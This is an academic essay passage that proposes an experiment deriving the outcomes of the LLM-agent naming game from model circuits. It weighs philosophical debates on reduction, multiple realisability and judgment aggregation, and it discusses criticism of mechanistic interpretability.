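### An experiment that would cover every link

The two-word naming game would be a good setting for a full derivation of group behaviour from circuits. Aghzal and colleagues note that most successful explanations of model internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and this game nearly fits that description. Flint and colleagues have already derived group outcomes from response tables, so the missing step is to derive the table from a circuit. A hard test would be to explain why Llama 3.1 agents prefer "straight" over "gay" and why this preference reverses in larger groups.

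The experiment could go as follows:

1. Search for the circuit using, say, 300 of the 1,365 possible histories. Write it down as a calculation that takes a history and gives the probability of each word.
2. Use this calculation to fill in the rest of the response table, without running the model on the other histories.
3. Put the table into a simulation and publish a forecast of how often each word will win in groups of 4, 6 and 24.
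4. Choose a change to the circuit, such as halving the output of one attention head, and forecast its effect on the table and on the groups.
5. Run real groups with and without the change. As a control, run groups with an equally large change to components outside the circuit.
6. Measure the altered model's full table directly. If this table predicts the groups correctly but the one calculated from the circuit does not, the account of the circuit is wrong. If both fail, the error is probably in the simulation of the group.

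The researchers could also alter only half of the agents in a group. Any change in the others would then have to come from the words they read, so the experiment would be a simple version of the tracing that Lee and colleagues propose.

Running the groups would be practical. Each round has 24 encounters between two agents, so a 40-round run with a group of 24 needs 24 × 2 × 40 = 1,920 calls to the model. Four hundred runs, enough to estimate a word's chance of winning to within about 5 percentage points, would need 768,000 calls. That is fewer than half as many as Baumann and Starnini used to measure the response to a single post. The hard part would be finding a circuit that gives accurate probabilities for histories the researchers have not tested.

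The earlier toy population shows what the fourth step would involve. An agent that last heard A repeats it 95% of the time, one that last heard B says A 10% of the time, and the share saying A settles at two thirds. Suppose the researchers conclude from the circuit that halving a certain head will lower the log-odds of repeating A by 1, without affecting agents that last heard B. The chance of repeating A then falls to 87.5%, and the share saying A settles at

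0.10 / (0.10 + 0.125) = 0.44

They would therefore forecast that the majority switches from A to B. Any reduction in the log-odds of more than about 0.75 would be enough to cause the switch. If they had correctly identified the head but estimated its effect as 0.5 instead of 1, they would have forecast a share of 56% and missed the switch.

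## Would a derivation from circuits be an explanation?

If the proposed experiment on the two-word naming game succeeded at every step, researchers would have derived the group's behaviour from the internals of one model. Whether they would also have explained it depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly using minds and societies as examples.

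### Growing a pattern

Joshua Epstein, who builds agent-based models of societies, sets a standard for explanation that favours reductionists. In *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein 1999), his motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He holds that explaining how a social pattern arises means showing how agents could produce it by following their own rules and interacting locally.

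An explanation of an emergent pattern has to show how the pattern arises as well as why it would last. In the naming game, the stability of agreement on "gay" explains why a large group of Llama 3.1 agents would keep that agreement once they reached it. Explaining how they reach it also requires following the group from the start, when the agents' memories are empty.

A derivation from circuits would do this, and it would be a derivation in the strict sense, as Bedau's simulations are. Epstein points out that every run of an agent-based model is a logical deduction, because the computer applies fixed rules to a starting state and even the random numbers come from a formula.

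Reproducing a pattern in a simulation is necessary but not sufficient to explain it. *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2005) gives an example from the Artificial Anasazi project, which simulates households in an Arizona valley from the year 800 to about 1300, when the real inhabitants left. If the simulated households reached the right places by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded, nobody would accept that as an explanation. The project's actual rules, based only on the environment, produced a steep fall in population around 1300 but left some people in the valley, which suggests that institutions or culture also played a part.

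Several sets of rules may produce the same pattern. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein proposes starting from the pattern and having a computer evolve agents that generate it, which could yield several candidates. He would choose between them by experimenting on individuals, perhaps in a psychology laboratory.

Such experiments are unusually easy with language models. Simulated agents with a built-in preference for M could also make M win the letter game, but the real agents showed no such preference when their memories were empty, so we can reject that explanation. The measured response table shows which rule the agents follow, so a researcher can meet Epstein's standard without examining the model's internals.

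Epstein also rejects the claim that no description of a single bee could explain a hive. A proper description includes how the bee responds to other bees, Epstein argues, so if simulated bees do not produce a hive, we have not described the bee adequately. Taken as a definition, this makes reductionism impossible to refute, because any failure to produce a hive would count against the description of the bee. Flint and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their table on single agents, so the behaviour of groups could have contradicted it.

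### The square peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a derivation from the smallest parts can fail to explain. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) examines his example of a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side fits through the square hole but not the round one.

Geometry explains why the square peg does not fit through the round hole. The peg's diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is wider than the hole. One could in principle derive the same result from the positions of all the molecules, but Putnam considers that a terrible explanation, if it is one at all. The molecular derivation includes a lot of irrelevant detail and obscures the fact that any rigid peg of that size would behave the same way.

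The same argument can be made about the majority-following experiment. The margin at which a group settles depends on β, which measures how strongly each agent follows the majority. An account of every attention head might also yield that margin, but the derivation would be far longer, and a reader could easily miss that any model with the same β would produce the same result.

Sober replies that an account that explains too much still explains. The peg's colour is irrelevant because it doesn't help cause the result, whereas the molecules do. Chemistry still helps to explain why smokers get cancer, even if different cigarettes contain different carcinogens. The molecular account of the peg would also explain why the peg is rigid and when it would crumble instead of going through.

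Putnam argues that the more general explanation is objectively better because science looks for laws. Sober accepts that science looks for laws, but notes that there may be laws about the small parts too.

The peg is an easy case because we already know which details to ignore. In the letter game, someone who dismissed the agents' rare departures from copying as irrelevant detail would have missed the reason M wins. But those departures are details of how agents respond, so a response table includes them without mentioning circuits. Putnam's objection is therefore stronger against circuits than against careful measurement of agents.

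### One law, many models

Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument in "Special Sciences" (1974), which is about fields such as psychology and economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Fodor took reduction to mean deriving the laws of such a field from physics using "bridge laws", which match each of the field's terms to a physical one. Pain probably has different physical bases in humans and octopuses, so the bridge law for pain would need a long list of physical alternatives joined by "or". Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to appear in any real law of physics.

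For groups of language models, the corresponding list would be "this circuit in Llama, or that circuit in GPT-4o, or another in Claude", and it would grow with every new model. Nobody has compared the circuits behind majority-following across these models, so the circuits may be more alike than the argument assumes.

Robert Richardson replied to Fodor in 1979 that a derivation needs a connection in only one direction, from the lower level to the higher. To derive how a Llama group behaves, it is enough that Llama's circuits produce Llama's responses, even if other circuits could produce them too.

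In a related reply, Jaegwon Kim argued that reductions can be local. Temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid it is slightly different, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists still regard temperature as a standard example of reduction, carried out separately for each kind of matter. Kim proposed the same for minds, with one reduction for each type of physical structure.

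A group of identical agents is an ideal case for a local reduction because every member has the same weights, while no two human brains are that similar. A group of different models would need a separate reduction for each model.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim also argued that anyone who accepts multiple realisability must either deny that mental types are genuine properties with effects of their own or identify them with physical types after all. His example was jade. The name covers two different minerals, so tests on one are no evidence about the other. If "majority-following" is like jade, finding the same curve in nine models gives us little reason to expect it in a tenth. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tenth model De Marzo and colleagues tested, did sometimes depart from that curve.

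Local reductions may have to cover very narrow cases, though. Terence Horgan suggested that even one person at one moment might have several physical ways of being in the same mental state. Similarly, the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied could often find a page element either in the list it was given or in its own history. A separate explanation for each route would be accurate, but the more finely we divide the cases, the fewer general statements we can make about agents.

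### Arrangement as part of the mechanism

Interpretability researchers call their explanations mechanistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say the field aims to uncover the causal mechanisms of neural networks, and argue that it needs philosophers to help clarify its concepts. Carl Craver and other philosophers of science say a mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation, so a list of parts without their organisation does not describe one.

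By Craver's test, something belongs to a mechanism if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes it. An attention head that copies a partner's word would pass if disabling it changed the group's convention and pushing the group towards another convention changed the head's activity. No known study has run both tests on an identified circuit in interacting agents.

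Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that a mechanistic explanation may leave out what the parts are made of and keep only the pattern of connections. They drew on research into small wiring patterns in gene networks. In one common pattern, gene A switches on gene B, and gene C switches on only while both A and B are active. If A is active only briefly, it stops before B has built up, so C stays off. Any three components connected this way will filter out brief signals.

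Passaro and colleagues' results need an explanation of this kind. Dissenters at the hubs overturned a convention far more easily than dissenters in poorly connected positions, even though the response tables were the same.

On this view, the derivation from circuits would explain the group's behaviour only if it included who meets whom, what each agent sees, and how memories change. The explanation would then have several levels, with attention heads explaining the agents' responses and the arrangement of those responses explaining the group's behaviour. Reductionists who already accept explanations in terms of "the parts and their arrangement" have little to object to, although Levy and Bechtel would often leave the heads out of the explanation.

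Bulle (2023) describes another middle position, the "holism of parts", in which the important properties of the parts depend on their participating in the whole, but the whole is not a separate force acting on them. For agents with fixed weights, even this position is stronger than the experiments require, because the group determines which entries of the response table an agent uses without changing the entries themselves.

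Some holists go further and hold that group-level explanations do not always need a foundation in individuals, a view included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*. An epidemic model trained by Dyer and colleagues shows the risk of leaving individuals out. It wrongly forecast more infections under a lockdown, an error that anyone who knew how one person infects another would have recognised.

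### Three voters

Groups that vote can hold a view that most of their members reject. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use the example of a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
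| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". If three judges decided on p and q by tossing coins, this pattern would occur about 9% of the time, in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers.

The court can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on p and q and drawing the conclusion from the results. With the votes in the table, it would find the defendant liable. Now suppose judge 2 had agreed with judge 1 that there was a valid contract but no breach. Each judge would have the same opinion about liability as before, with two against and one in favour. But only one judge would now find a breach, so the court would find the defendant not liable. The judges' opinions about liability therefore do not determine the court's verdict on liability.

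With three premises, a group can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet two of the three accept each premise.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, treat all members equally, treat all propositions alike and still guarantee a complete and consistent set of group views.

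This rules out a simple form of reduction, in which the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question. The group's views could still reduce to the members' views on all the questions, together with the voting rule. List and Pettit make this point in *Group agency and supervenience* (2005), and think their account leaves nothing mysterious about group agency. Flanagan (2017), who is more sceptical of group agency, holds that a group's intention must follow from its members' attitudes by a rule. He concludes from the voting results that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational.

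For software agents, the rule is written in code, so it clearly exists. Suppose three agents vote separately on whether a program works and whether it is secure, and another program releases it if both votes pass. Suppose also that their opinions split as the judges' did, so that one agent thinks the program both works and is secure, one thinks it only works, and one thinks it is only secure. Both votes pass, but a perfect probe for "this should be released" would find that two of the three agents disagree with the release. This mismatch would arise because the researchers probed for the wrong proposition and ignored the voting rule, not because anything was missing from the agents' internals.

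### When the responses already predict the group

Putnam's complaint about irrelevant detail has an exact counterpart for groups of language models. Once we have a complete response table and know the arrangement (who meets whom, what they see and how they start), learning about the circuits cannot improve the forecast:

P(outcome | table, arrangement, circuits) = P(outcome | table, arrangement)

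The equation holds if the agents affect each other only through the choices in the table and their weights stay fixed. Two models with different circuits but identical tables would then give a group the same odds of every outcome.

This is a good reason not to look for circuits if we only want a forecast and can measure the table, but it doesn't prove that circuits explain nothing. Someone who sees the ninth domino in a row fall can predict that the tenth will fall without knowing about the first, but the first is still part of the explanation. Someone who knew the complete circuits could also calculate the table, so the table would add nothing to their forecast. The table's advantage is that it is shorter and much easier to obtain.

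Circuits could improve predictions only where nobody has measured the responses, such as on untested prompts. For example, if a circuit used only the number of agents on each side, that would be a reason to trust De Marzo and colleagues' curve on lists of opinions they had not tried. Studying circuits might also reveal a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes an agent change its vote, which no table of measured responses would show unless someone had tested that phrase.

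So far this is mostly a hope, since even Kumarappan and Mujoo's probe had to read activations from the actual prompt. The two-word game also has no untested prompts left, because Flint and colleagues measured all 1,365.

Derivation from circuits is less promising for a new model. The window of layers that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B share did nothing to explain why a wrong jury swayed one more often than the other. For a small game, measuring a new model's table takes 1,365 short runs, far less work than finding the model's circuit.

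The case for circuit-level explanation is strongest when someone wants to change the model itself. A response table has no entry for what happens if we halve the output of an attention head, though we could make the change and measure a new table. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so trying each in turn on every history would take about 1.4 million runs, fewer than Baumann and Starnini used for a single post. Trying every pair of heads would take about 715 million, and larger combinations would soon require too many runs to be feasible. Understanding the circuit could narrow the search to a few heads and suggest which other behaviours the change might damage.

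### The case against starting at the bottom

Some critics doubt that researchers will ever understand circuits well enough for such a derivation. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, that the mechanistic approach was probably a mistake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay the month before calling for more work on interpretability.

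Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, living things and minds, which scientists usually study through large-scale properties. Meteorologists, for example, do not track every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, they suggest, we could probably have built a much simpler model. Any explanation short enough to understand would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

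They also point to a record of disappointments:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, hardly changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence until researchers tried another dataset.
- Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in its Chinchilla model, and they worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.
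- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest.

The argument about unusual cases is the most serious one for groups. The copying rule in the letter game failed for exactly this reason.

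The argument about length is weaker. It may hold for a whole model, but an explanation of group behaviour needs to cover only the responses that affect the group. For example, a curve with one adjustable number describes how most of the tested models follow a majority, although it could not replace those models, which do much more.

The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Aghzal and colleagues corrected far more of their web agent's errors by steering along a direction in its activations than by intervening on particular components. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, although the direction was as sensitive to a change of format as the Chinchilla components were. But Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the effect of a wrong jury to a few layers and showed that a dissenter acts there too, which makes it hard to maintain Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns are "roughly nonexistent".

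Interpretability researchers can also reply that they do not work molecule by molecule. Olah and colleagues' features and circuits are already larger units, chosen because they are meaningful, much as neuroscientists study brain pathways without describing each atom. Weather forecasting isn't purely top-down either, since forecasters use the laws of physics to calculate how blocks of air move. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working at the level with the most general rules. For a group, that level may be the margin of a vote or the share of agents playing a word, which is still far above a representation inside one agent.

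The two sides have moved closer since the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned from complete reverse-engineering to more practical aims such as monitoring. A partial account can be enough for a useful monitor, but deriving which word a group will choose requires a more complete one.
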